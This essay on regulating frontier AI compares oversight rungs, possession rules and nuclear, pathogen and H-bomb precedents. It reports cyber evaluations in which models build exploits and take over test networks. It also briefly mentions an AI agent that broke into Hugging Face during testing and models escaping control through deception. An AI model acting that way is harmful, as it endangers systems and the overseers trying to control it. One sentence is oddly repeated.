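# Dangerous AI capability in private hands: state oversight, law before harm, and the use of precedent

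## The question and its terms

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and test them for abilities that could do large-scale damage, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. These companies are now known as frontier developers. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed rules for them in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), and judged that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have such abilities. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that one of its models now had a cyberattack ability of this kind.

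This raises two questions. The first is who may hold such an ability: a private company, only a state, or conceivably an AI system itself. A holder is whoever can decide whether to use it. The second question is whether the law may step in before anyone has been harmed or only afterwards.

A speed limit is a pre-harm rule because it binds drivers who have hit nobody, while damages for a crash are an after-harm rule. A possession rule is a stricter kind of pre-harm rule that bans or licenses having a thing, whatever its owner means to do with it. Laws on explosives often work this way. The two parts of the question are therefore connected. Anyone who concludes that no private company may hold such a model has accepted a possession rule, and so has accepted law before harm. But someone can want an inspection before every release and still be content for companies to keep the models.

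### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause severe, large-scale harm if someone misused it or the system exercised it without control. Anderljung and colleagues' examples were letting a non-expert design and make new chemical or biological weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. They admitted that the threshold for "sufficiently dangerous" was unclear and that their definition was too loose for a regulator to use. They included models that *could* have such abilities as well as those that demonstrably do, because precautions such as risk assessments have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do.

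Legislators have since set numerical thresholds for harm rather than for ability. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and recorded in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), covers the foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

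An earlier draft of the California bill defined "dangerous capability", as Stanford Law School (2025) noted in an analysis that August, but the enacted text does not. It requires large developers to define their own thresholds for deciding when a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish their approach. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which extra duties begin.

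A capability described as "dangerous" can also be useful. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever acts on them first, and Anderljung and colleagues allowed that automated flaw-finding might eventually favour defenders, provided they patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

### Having it, giving access to it, using it

A company *has* a dangerous capability once a trained model with that ability is on its servers. It *gives access* when outsiders can give the model tasks. Someone *uses* the capability when the model breaks into something, or finds the flaw that lets a person do so. People arguing about AI policy often confuse these, though a rule that covers one may not cover the others.

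SB 53 distinguishes fairly well between deploying a model and developing, storing or using it. It covers risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Deployment triggers a public transparency report. A large developer has a lighter duty for models it uses only in-house. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes.

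OpenAI set similar limits on its own model. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers, which a programme called Daybreak Blue is meant to widen later. If the safeguards hold, the public can use the model but not all of its capabilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring systems around the model have to catch the rest, roughly one request in twelve.

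OpenAI also said that harm can occur without a malicious user, when the model takes actions that nobody authorised. This can happen during internal development, before any outsider has access. It blurs the line between having a capability and using it, because a company may find that its model has used a capability without any person choosing to use it. This is also why anyone lists AI systems among the possible holders.

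The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, shows why these distinctions matter. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, and incidents outside structured testing. As worded, it might well not cover the breach that prompted it, because that breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

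### The ladder of oversight

State oversight means any binding power of a public authority over a holder. It comes in degrees, which are easiest to picture as rungs.

1. No oversight. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, outside auditors and review by their boards. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts points out in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026); President Trump called it "morally binding".
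2. Disclosure. Under SB 53 a large developer must publish its safety framework, and any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. California learns things this way, but it gains no power to forbid a release.
3. Audit. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The state receives the report, and a developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat.
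4. Licence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill that Congress has not passed, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime.
5. State ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the owner of all fissionable material produced in the country.

An arrangement's rung depends on whether the authority can compel the company, whatever the company has promised. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the accord's signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois requires them. They are still on the bottom rung because the accord sets no penalty for a company that changes its mind. Even the Illinois audit does not certify that a model is safe.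 It checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including the safety framework the developer wrote for itself.

Powers to stop a model fall somewhere between audit and licence. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The company would not need approval in advance, as it would under a licence, and could carry on until the government ordered it to stop, so the government would have to notice the danger in time.

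Each rung can apply to possessing a capability, having access to it or using it, and people who agree on the rung may disagree about which of these it should cover. MONITOR's approval applies to release, whereas the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have government evaluators test a model before its developer deployed it, even internally. Anderljung and colleagues considered self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to be enough, and raised the possibility of licensing development as well as deployment.

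The ladder is also designed for private holders. SB 53 expressly excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and a state that owned a dangerous model outright would need a check other than a licence it issued to itself.

### Two senses of "precedent"

People on all sides of this debate appeal to precedent, but they mean different things by it. A binding precedent is an earlier court decision that a later court must either follow or distinguish, which means showing that the facts differ in a way that matters to the earlier court's reasoning. Which courts it binds depends on their place in the hierarchy. A ruling of the California Supreme Court on California law, for example, binds trial courts in California but not in Texas. If a town asks a judge to halt an activity before it causes the threatened harm, a claim lawyers call anticipatory nuisance, the judge must take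 account of what higher courts have said about such claims, even if the judge dislikes the result.

A historical analogy is a past technology, or the way a country regulated it, that someone cites as a guide to AI. An Associated Press story in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* compares AI testing to car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. A new group called Irreplaceable has modeled its campaign for a halt to frontier development on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Such comparisons may well persuade a legislator, but they do not legally oblige any court or agency to act. The government crash-tests cars because Congress passed statutes about cars.

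The two senses of "precedent" are easy to confuse because "there is precedent for this" fits both. Someone who says there is precedent for licensing a dangerous technology usually means that a legislature once chose to license a different one. That choice is some evidence that licensing is workable, but not that current law allows an official to demand a licence for an AI model.

The confusion is also understandable because courts, too, reason by likeness. To apply an old ruling about explosives to an AI model, a judge must decide that the model resembles explosives in the way that mattered to the earlier court. But the judge's finding settles the parties' rights and may bind later courts, whereas a campaigner who draws a comparison still has to win votes.

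### The test results of 2026

Until recently one could treat all this as preparation for a distant case. Two sets of tests make it a practical matter.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then still in development. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold of its Preparedness Framework. A model meets this threshold if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

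The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led trials. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In the expert-led trials, it built an attack on a hardened browser that could run commands on the host machine if a user only opened an HTML file, and another on a hardened operating system that gave an ordinary user account full control.

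The published benchmark results reflect the model with Daybreak Blue access, which the default product does not give. I would not call the finding independent, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation and judged the outcome. A company has a motive to advertise a powerful model, but this label also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, so the finding is hard to dismiss as marketing.

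The finding is not an independent one, but it is hard to dismiss as marketing.

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reports its independent tests of a model that Anthropic had announced in April 2026. The main exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

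The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck alone could account for a rise from three to six. A second exercise, "Cooling Tower", is a stronger sign of progress because the earlier version could not complete it and the newer one solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

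These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI's trials partly address that question because they used a hardened browser and operating system, but they tested programs on a test bench, not a live network with staff responding. In another respect, the institute's tests understate the danger, because it capped how much text the model could process in each attempt and performance was still rising at the cap.

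Both sets of tests showed an ability under stated conditions but did not measure harm. Whether that ability leads to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage depends on who has access, what they attack and how quickly the victims recover. The Hugging Face breach shows that real intrusions can happen, but it does not show that catastrophic ones will.

### The position in early December 2026

The United States still has no general federal statute on frontier AI, a gap that Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) described in October. At the start of December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a bill should contain. Hashim and colleagues report three serious proposals, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. California, New York and Illinois have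 their own acts, and the EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. A new Congress arrives in January with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). With 56 senators, Democrats would be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who advocates much stricter rules, expects to be pretty hard to reach at today's level of concern.

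## When the law forbids having something, not only using it

Neither California's SB 53 nor the release approval in the MONITOR bill stops a company from training a model with a dangerous capability and keeping it. By contrast, American law makes it an offence merely to have plutonium or anthrax without permission.

U.S. law on biological weapons includes one possession offence that depends on intended use as a weapon and another that does not. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* makes it a crime to possess a germ or toxin "for use as a weapon", so a prosecutor must prove that the holder meant to use it that way. A separate offence in the U.S. Code's *Title 18* covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent on a government list without the required registration. A scientist who knowingly keeps an unregistered vial of a listed agent commits this second offence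 even if the вial is for vaccine research.

The registration offence is a possession rule. It lets the police act while the vial is still in the freezer, without having to prove that anyone planned to use it. It also criminalises people who would never have hurt anyone, so it needs more justification than a law against poisoning.

### The argument in four premises

The usual justification has four premises:

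1. Misuse would cause harm too great for anyone to compensate.
2. The threat of punishment afterwards would deter too few of the possible holders.
3. The authorities can detect who holds the thing, and can tell holding it apart from innocent activity.
4. The state can license lawful holders at a bearable cost.

If all four premises are true, the state should forbid anyone to have the thing without a licence. The premises about harm and deterrence explain why banning misuse is not enough, and those about detection and cost explain why banning possession could work.

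Compensation fails when the victims are dead or the holder cannot pay. Inability to pay also weakens the holder's reason to be careful. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it reason to spend only $100 million. Insurance would close the gap if an insurer were willing to sell a $100 billion policy.

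Even very effective deterrence may not be enough. If a thousand people each hold a weapon that could destroy a city, and fear of prison restrains 999 of them, the remaining one can still destroy a city. Some holders cannot be deterred at all, such as an attacker who expects to die or a foreign government that no court can punish. The threat of punishment can make a laboratory more careful, but it cannot rule out an accident.

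The premises trade off to some extent. The more harm a single misuse could do, the more expense and the more gaps in detection a legislature can reasonably accept. But if violations can't be detected at all, a ban is harder to justify even when the potential harm is great, because it takes the thing away only from people who obey the law.

### Nuclear material

Congress went further than licensing with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country and required it to compensate previous owners. Sixty days after the act took effect, it became unlawful to possess or transfer this material without the commission's authorisation. Congress imposed these rules while declaring that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that it expected to revise the law.

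The rules were stricter for materials that were closer to a bomb. The commission could lend plutonium to researchers, doctors and licensed users, but never enough for any of them to build a weapon. It had to recall the material from anyone who broke its safety standards or used it for an undeclared purpose. Private owners could keep ordinary uranium and thorium, but anyone who transferred or received them after mining needed a licence, unless the commission thought the quantity unimportant.

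The Supreme Court recounted in *Duke Power* (1978) that Congress had expected nuclear power to be a government monopoly but decided within a decade that private companies should take part. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let them build and run reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel, and anyone possessing it still needed a licence, whose terms had to prevent any user from building a weapon.

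Ten years later, in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, President Johnson (1964) announced that the government would no longer have to own the fuel either, though it would keep the necessary control over it. A company could now own its fuel but still needed permission to possess it. A state can therefore control who possesses something without owning it. This matters for AI because people sometimes argue as if nationalisation were the only alternative to a free market in dangerous models.

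Few companies sought the licences at first, because they feared the damages they might have to pay. Burger reports that industry witnesses told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they would not take part in nuclear power unless lawmakers limited their liability. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which became law on 2 September 1957, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. According to EBSCO, a publisher of library reference works, $60 million of this was to come from private insurance, the most insurers would sell, and $500 million from the government.

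These figures support the premise about harm. Insurers, whose business is pricing risk, would cover only about a tenth of even the capped amount. They may also have been cautious because in 1957 they had almost no accident records from which to calculate a premium.

Congress deliberately weakened a rule that applies after harm when it set the cap. People living near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to have the cap struck down, and a trial judge agreed, partly because he thought it encouraged irresponsibility. The Supreme Court overturned his ruling. Burger replied that the cap did not change the rigorous review every reactor needed before it was licensed, and that the utility itself would suffer perhaps the largest losses in an accident. He conceded that any figure for the cap would be arbitrary, but thought an accident with damage above it was extremely unlikely.

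As Burger's point about the review shows, the state can threaten less after an accident if a licence controls the danger in advance. A cap without a strict licence would have left neither control in advance nor a strong threat of liability afterwards. The arrangement has not been tested very hard. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the insurers paid about $71 million, roughly an eighth of the cap.

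The money now comes mainly from the industry. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total above $16 billion. This gives operators a financial interest in one another's safety. Congress has extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

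Knowledge was harder to control than plutonium. The 1946 act classed all data on making atomic weapons as restricted data unless the commission cleared them for publication, but Congress did not make it an offence merely to have them. The offences included acquiring the data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and passing them on with that intent or with reason to believe they would be used that way. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home could lawfully know it but had to report it to the commission if it amounted to an invention.

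In 1979 the government tried to use the later version of this law against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that parts of it were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors decided to publish the article anyway, the government sued.

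According to an account from Middle Tennessee State University, Morland maintained that he had used only unclassified sources. This was no defence under the government's theory. Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that the government did not have to show a leak, or even that anyone had ever classified the information. It had to show only that the information met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute required. Under this theory, a private citizen's own synthesis of library books could be secret from the moment he wrote it down.

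District Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb until a full hearing. Only five countries then had the weapon, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop it sooner. He did not consider the article a recipe, since nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home. He accepted that some of the material was public, but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not, and that choosing and combining the public parts took expertise.

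Warren decided the case by comparing the two mistakes he could make, a comparison he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help to bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could correct. He was in effect applying the premise about irreparable harm to publication. He knew of no earlier order of this kind against an American publication.

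The order lasted about six months, but the secret was already coming out. In a recording from Minnesota's public radio network (MPR, 1979), a speaker for the magazine's side said the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries for a week and then printed the article he wrote on thermonuclear weapons. The order barred the speaker from telling his audience whether that article was accurate.

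In September another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. The government gave up the next day, The Harvard Crimson reported in *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. According to The Progressive, an appeals court vacated the injunction on 28 September, and the magazine printed Morland's article unchanged. Its editors claimed that the attempt to suppress the article had released far more technical information than the article contained. They had an obvious interest in believing this, but the government's decision to give up suggests that it also saw no point in continuing.

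Warren was a trial judge and the appeals court vacated his order, so his decision is not a binding precedent. It is still useful as an example of what happens when a state tries to treat knowledge like plutonium. The government knew about the article because the magazine had sent it in, which an author trying to evade the law would not have done. The Atomic Energy Commission could recall a shipment of plutonium, but the government could not recall what the newspapers had printed.

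### Dangerous pathogens

American law on pathogens reached a possession rule in three steps, each after an alarming event.

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, of Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection. Prosecutors had to charge him with fraud over the order, because having the bacteria was not a crime. Congress responded in 1996 with a law under which laboratories that shipped or received agents on a federal list had to register and document each shipment. A laboratory that already had a listed agent and never sent it anywhere did not have to tell anyone.

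The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the first possession offence. Congress included it in the USA PATRIOT Act of 26 October that year, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. It originally barred only "restricted persons", such as fugitives and people with serious criminal convictions, from having a listed agent.

By the time that law passed, someone had posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. Five people died. In June 2002 Congress extended the offence to anyone who held a listed agent without registering. It also created the system still in use, in which laboratories register with the federal government and the Justice Department screens the people who will have access.

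The anthrax case also shows a weakness of registration. The FBI concluded that the sender was a researcher at the Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the sort of person a licensing authority would have approved. Licensing reduces the number of holders and lets the state check on them, but it cannot guarantee that they are harmless. The same is true of an AI company with a dangerous model, however respectable.

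### Plutonium, germs, lock picks and model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The table applies the four premises to weights and to three more familiar objects.

| | Harm too great to compensate? | Punishment deters too few? | Can the authorities detect it? | Is a licence affordable? |
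|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes, for a few users |
| Listed pathogen | Yes, at worst | Yes | Partly | Yes, for laboratories |
| Lock picks | No | No | No | Hardly worth it |
| Weights of a frontier model | Depends on the model | Not for developers; yes for thieves | Training yes, copies no | Yes for developers, no for everyone with a copy |

Lock picks meet almost none of the conditions for banning possession. Insurance can cover the loss from a burglary, and a small piece of bent metal is easy to hide and has innocent uses. The law therefore usually makes intent part of the offense. In California, for example, having a lock pick is a crime only if the holder intends to break in somewhere.

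Pathogens are the more instructive comparison for model weights, because both can be reproduced. A trace of bacteria can grow into a stock, and the anthrax bacterium lives in soil, so no inspector could find every vial. The law relies on legitimate laboratories to register themselves, and it lets the police bring charges when they find an unregistered vial. Imperfect detection has not made the rule useless, partly because keeping and growing a dangerous germ still takes skill and equipment.

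Model weights are even harder to detect because they are files, which need no freezer and give off no radiation. Every copy also works as well as the original. Governments had the same problem when they tried to control encryption software. Running a very large model takes a lot of hardware, so a stolen copy is less useful to people without that hardware. But once a developer has published the weights, a law against having them would have to apply to everyone who has downloaded them.

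Models differ in how much harm they could do. One that can break into a single weakly defended computer is not much more dangerous than a lock pick, but one that could break into thousands of hospitals at once might well satisfy the premise about harm. The cyber tests of 2026 make such a model easier to imagine.

Deterrence depends on who has the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have known addresses and a great deal to lose, so the threat of damages or prosecution should deter them more than it would a terrorist. This is an argument for leaving developers under rules that apply only after harm. The argument is weaker where damage could exceed everything the company owns, as in the example of the $10 billion company. Such rules also give no protection against a thief or a foreign intelligence service that copies the weights.

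The few developers that already spend billions on computing could afford a licence, and it might protect them from new competitors. Congress foresaw that danger in 1946 and instructed the Atomic Energy Commission to refuse licences that would foster a monopoly or to attach conditions that would prevent one.

Requiring knowledge creates a further difficulty. The pathogen offence applies to someone who *knowingly* possesses a listed agent, and a laboratory generally knows what is in its freezer. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unexpectedly and go undetected. A developer that had not tested its model could then truthfully claim not to know that the model had such a capability. An AI law copied from the pathogen law would give companies a reason not to test their models, unless it also required testing.

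### The objection that there is no separate object to ban

The main objection to a possession rule for AI is that the rule needs an object to forbid, and a dangerous capability does not seem to be one. This problem is more basic than the difficulty of finding copies. Developers train a model on a broad mass of text and code, which gives it skill at attacking computers along with skill at writing and repairing software. Nobody can remove the first skill and leave the second. A ban on holding the capability would therefore ban holding the whole model, including for uses in medicine or engineering.

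In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast AI with nuclear power, where a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Nuclear energy arrangements between the United States and nearly 50 countries depend on this distinction. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, where a system that helps design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They somewhat overstate the contrast by claiming that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since France does it to make reactor fuel. Even so, inspectors can see a plant that extracts plutonium, while a developer needs no comparable plant to turn a model that can find software flaws into one that can exploit them.

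The objection is weaker for narrow models. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that researchers instructed to look for poisonous molecules instead of safe ones. It proposed more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A model built only to design poisons would be a distinct object with little innocent use, and Anderljung and colleagues think targeted laws suit such models better than rules for general ones. But the researchers had started with a useful medical tool and changed its goal, so the difference between a harmful narrow model and a useful one can be small.

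One reply is that the state can control the making of general models even if it cannot isolate a capability within them. Training a frontier model takes very many advanced chips, which are physical, expensive and made by few suppliers. Klyman and Piliero, who think AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, accept that the two are similar in this respect. They wrote in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Congress took the same approach in the 1946 act, which required a licence to make or acquire equipment for producing plutonium, but exempted research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time.

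This reply answers only part of the objection. A rule on large training runs covers models because they might be dangerous, even if they turn out not to be, and it becomes less effective if better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using the amount of computing as a first filter, but warn that good data and new algorithms can also produce a leading model. Klyman and Piliero add that preventing a model's spread will be next to impossible once it exists, and that many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download. Control over training may therefore delay the danger rather than prevent it permanently, although Warren thought that a delay of a few years could be worth a great deal in the case of hydrogen bombs.

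The other reply is that the state can license access to a model, though it cannot license knowledge. No court could take back what people had learned from Hansen's letter once they had read it. But someone who uses a model through an account on the developer's servers never receives the weights. The developer can check who the customer is, record what they ask for, and close the account. Similarly, the commission lent plutonium and could recall it from a user who broke the rules.

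OpenAI's limits on Astra already work in this way. They show that a company can restrict a capability without removing it from the model, which weakens the claim that there is nothing to regulate. But the limits don't stop every prohibited use, and OpenAI may change them because they are its own policy. A state licence could make such limits compulsory and require the company to guard the weights against theft, since the company can't stop someone from using a stolen copy by closing their account.

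Klyman and Piliero doubt that even this would be enough, because anyone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards cheaply. Their point is strongest for published weights. A company that keeps the weights to itself can refuse to retrain the model for an outsider, or can test the retrained model before giving access to it. An inspector could check whether the company does so reliably. But a licence for customers would not restrain the company itself, whose staff and AI agents can use the model without going through the checks on customers.

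## Who may hold it: a company, a state or the AI itself

A licence for customers leaves the company itself in charge of the model. Some people think no private company should be in that position, and their argument usually runs like this:

1. Some AI capabilities rival a state's own armed force, or soon will.
2. Only an authority that the public can remove may hold force of that kind.
3. The public cannot remove the management of a private company.

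It follows that a company may not hold such a capability on its own terms.

### The argument from accountability

Ben Thompson's much-discussed *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery in early March 2026, addressed Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally. He argued that the United States can bomb Iran but does not dare bomb North Korea, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and that a company with something equally powerful would be building a power base that might rival the American military. He thought the company would then have to accept a subservient position, or the government would destroy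 it or remove Amodei.

He conceded that current models obviously do not rival the military. The first premise is therefore a forecast, and Thompson borrowed it from Amodei.

Thompson also distinguished his argument from a more democratic one by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Luckey asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He pointed out that even a contract that allows autonomous weapons only for defence requires someone to decide what counts as defence. Thompson agreed, but his own argument, which he called "much more basic and brutal", was that the United States will not tolerate an independent power structure that seeks to be free of its control.

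That version does not depend on the second premise. It would apply just as well to a dictatorship, which would not tolerate a rival either. This may be why readers disagreed sharply about the essay. Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations, and quoted another journalist who had called the essay "a full-throated case for fascism".

Wiblin (2026) objects that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful governments do to accepting it. Thompson regards his argument as descriptive and does not endorse the Pentagon's conduct, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), a summary of an interview from the same week. But a description of what governments will tolerate cannot settle what a company *may* hold. For that, the argument needs Luckey's premise about democracy or some other reason to prefer the state.

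The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* that a state needs a monopoly on force, because a state whose army a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe. Smith says this is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. The tank is a poor example, since federal law does let private owners register a working tank gun as a "destructive device". The bomb is a better example, because the military could not stop its owner from destroying a city of his choice, even though he could not defeat the whole US military.

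Smith's reason is stronger than Thompson's because it explains why citizens, not only their rulers, should want the state to win. But it holds only if the state uses its monopoly for the citizens' benefit.

### The private bomb-maker

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm a16z, presents the argument as a story. The reader is President Truman in mid-1945, facing an invasion of Japan with projected casualties in the millions. J. Robert Oppenheimer telephones. In the story he runs the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that sells fast food and weapons and has just tested an atomic bomb.

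McBombalds has two bombs in stock, and Truman wants to buy them. Oppenheimer says his board is not comfortable with using them on cities. He offers to demonstrate a bomb somewhere uninhabited, or to ship one with a kill switch that disarms it near any population centre. McBombalds will keep its own arsenal, on which it can disable the switch, but Oppenheimer assures Truman that he and his colleagues can be trusted.

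Torenberg admits that the right answer is not obvious, and that the American government will not always be the best steward of an invention. But he thinks the only remaining choice is whom to entrust with such weapons, not whether to build them. He therefore argues that anyone who objects to the government holding them should explain why somebody else deserves the power.

The story is persuasive partly because McBombalds both refuses to sell bombs for use on cities and keeps bombs for itself. The private arsenal contributes much more to this effect than the refusal does. If McBombalds kept no bombs and simply declined to make them for that purpose, it would resemble a chemist who refuses to make poison gas, and many people would admire it. If it sold Truman everything he asked for, with no conditions, but kept twenty bombs in a warehouse, that would still be intolerable.

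An AI developer is closer to the company with the warehouse. It keeps the model's weights whatever terms it agrees to with the Pentagon, so it remains a private holder even if it accepts every government demand. Wiblin makes a similar point about the government's motives, arguing that if officials feared private power on a nuclear scale, they would act on the whole industry and bring legislation to Congress instead of punishing one company over a contract.

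The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to the nuclear comparison in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He accepts that no government would let the only company able to build nuclear weapons veto their use. But he argues that a government that dislikes Anthropic's terms can buy from half a dozen competitors, so it is hard to claim that the government must take over Anthropic. This is a good argument against the claim that the state may force a company to supply it, but it does not address the worry about arsenals, because six companies with arsenals are not obviously safer than one. Smith describes this future as a world ruled by a few warlords.

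### What a government could do with it

The second premise assumes that the public can remove its rulers. The oldest objection to state control is that rulers may use the capability to stay in power, or to control the people who are supposed to keep them in check.

Patel estimates the cost of one such use, having a model watch all of America's roughly 100 million surveillance cameras. If the model looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, it would process roughly 315 trillion frames a year. At 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the annual cost to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

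The arithmetic is right, though the price may not keep falling so fast, and the figure leaves out the cost of getting the footage from millions of separate owners. The calculation shows that a shortage of staff has protected people's privacy more than the law has. Patel goes a little too far in saying that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank or a phone company, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant for a long record of a phone's movements. But the government can legally buy a great deal of personal data without a warrant, and until recently it lacked the people to read it all.

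A legal ban also does not always stop a government that interprets the law in secret. After 2001 the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a statute that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. According to Patel, the agency's theory was that all the records were relevant because some might later prove useful. Secret court orders approved the programme for years. Such secrecy is a particular problem for the premise about accountability, since voters cannot remove officials for something they don't know about.

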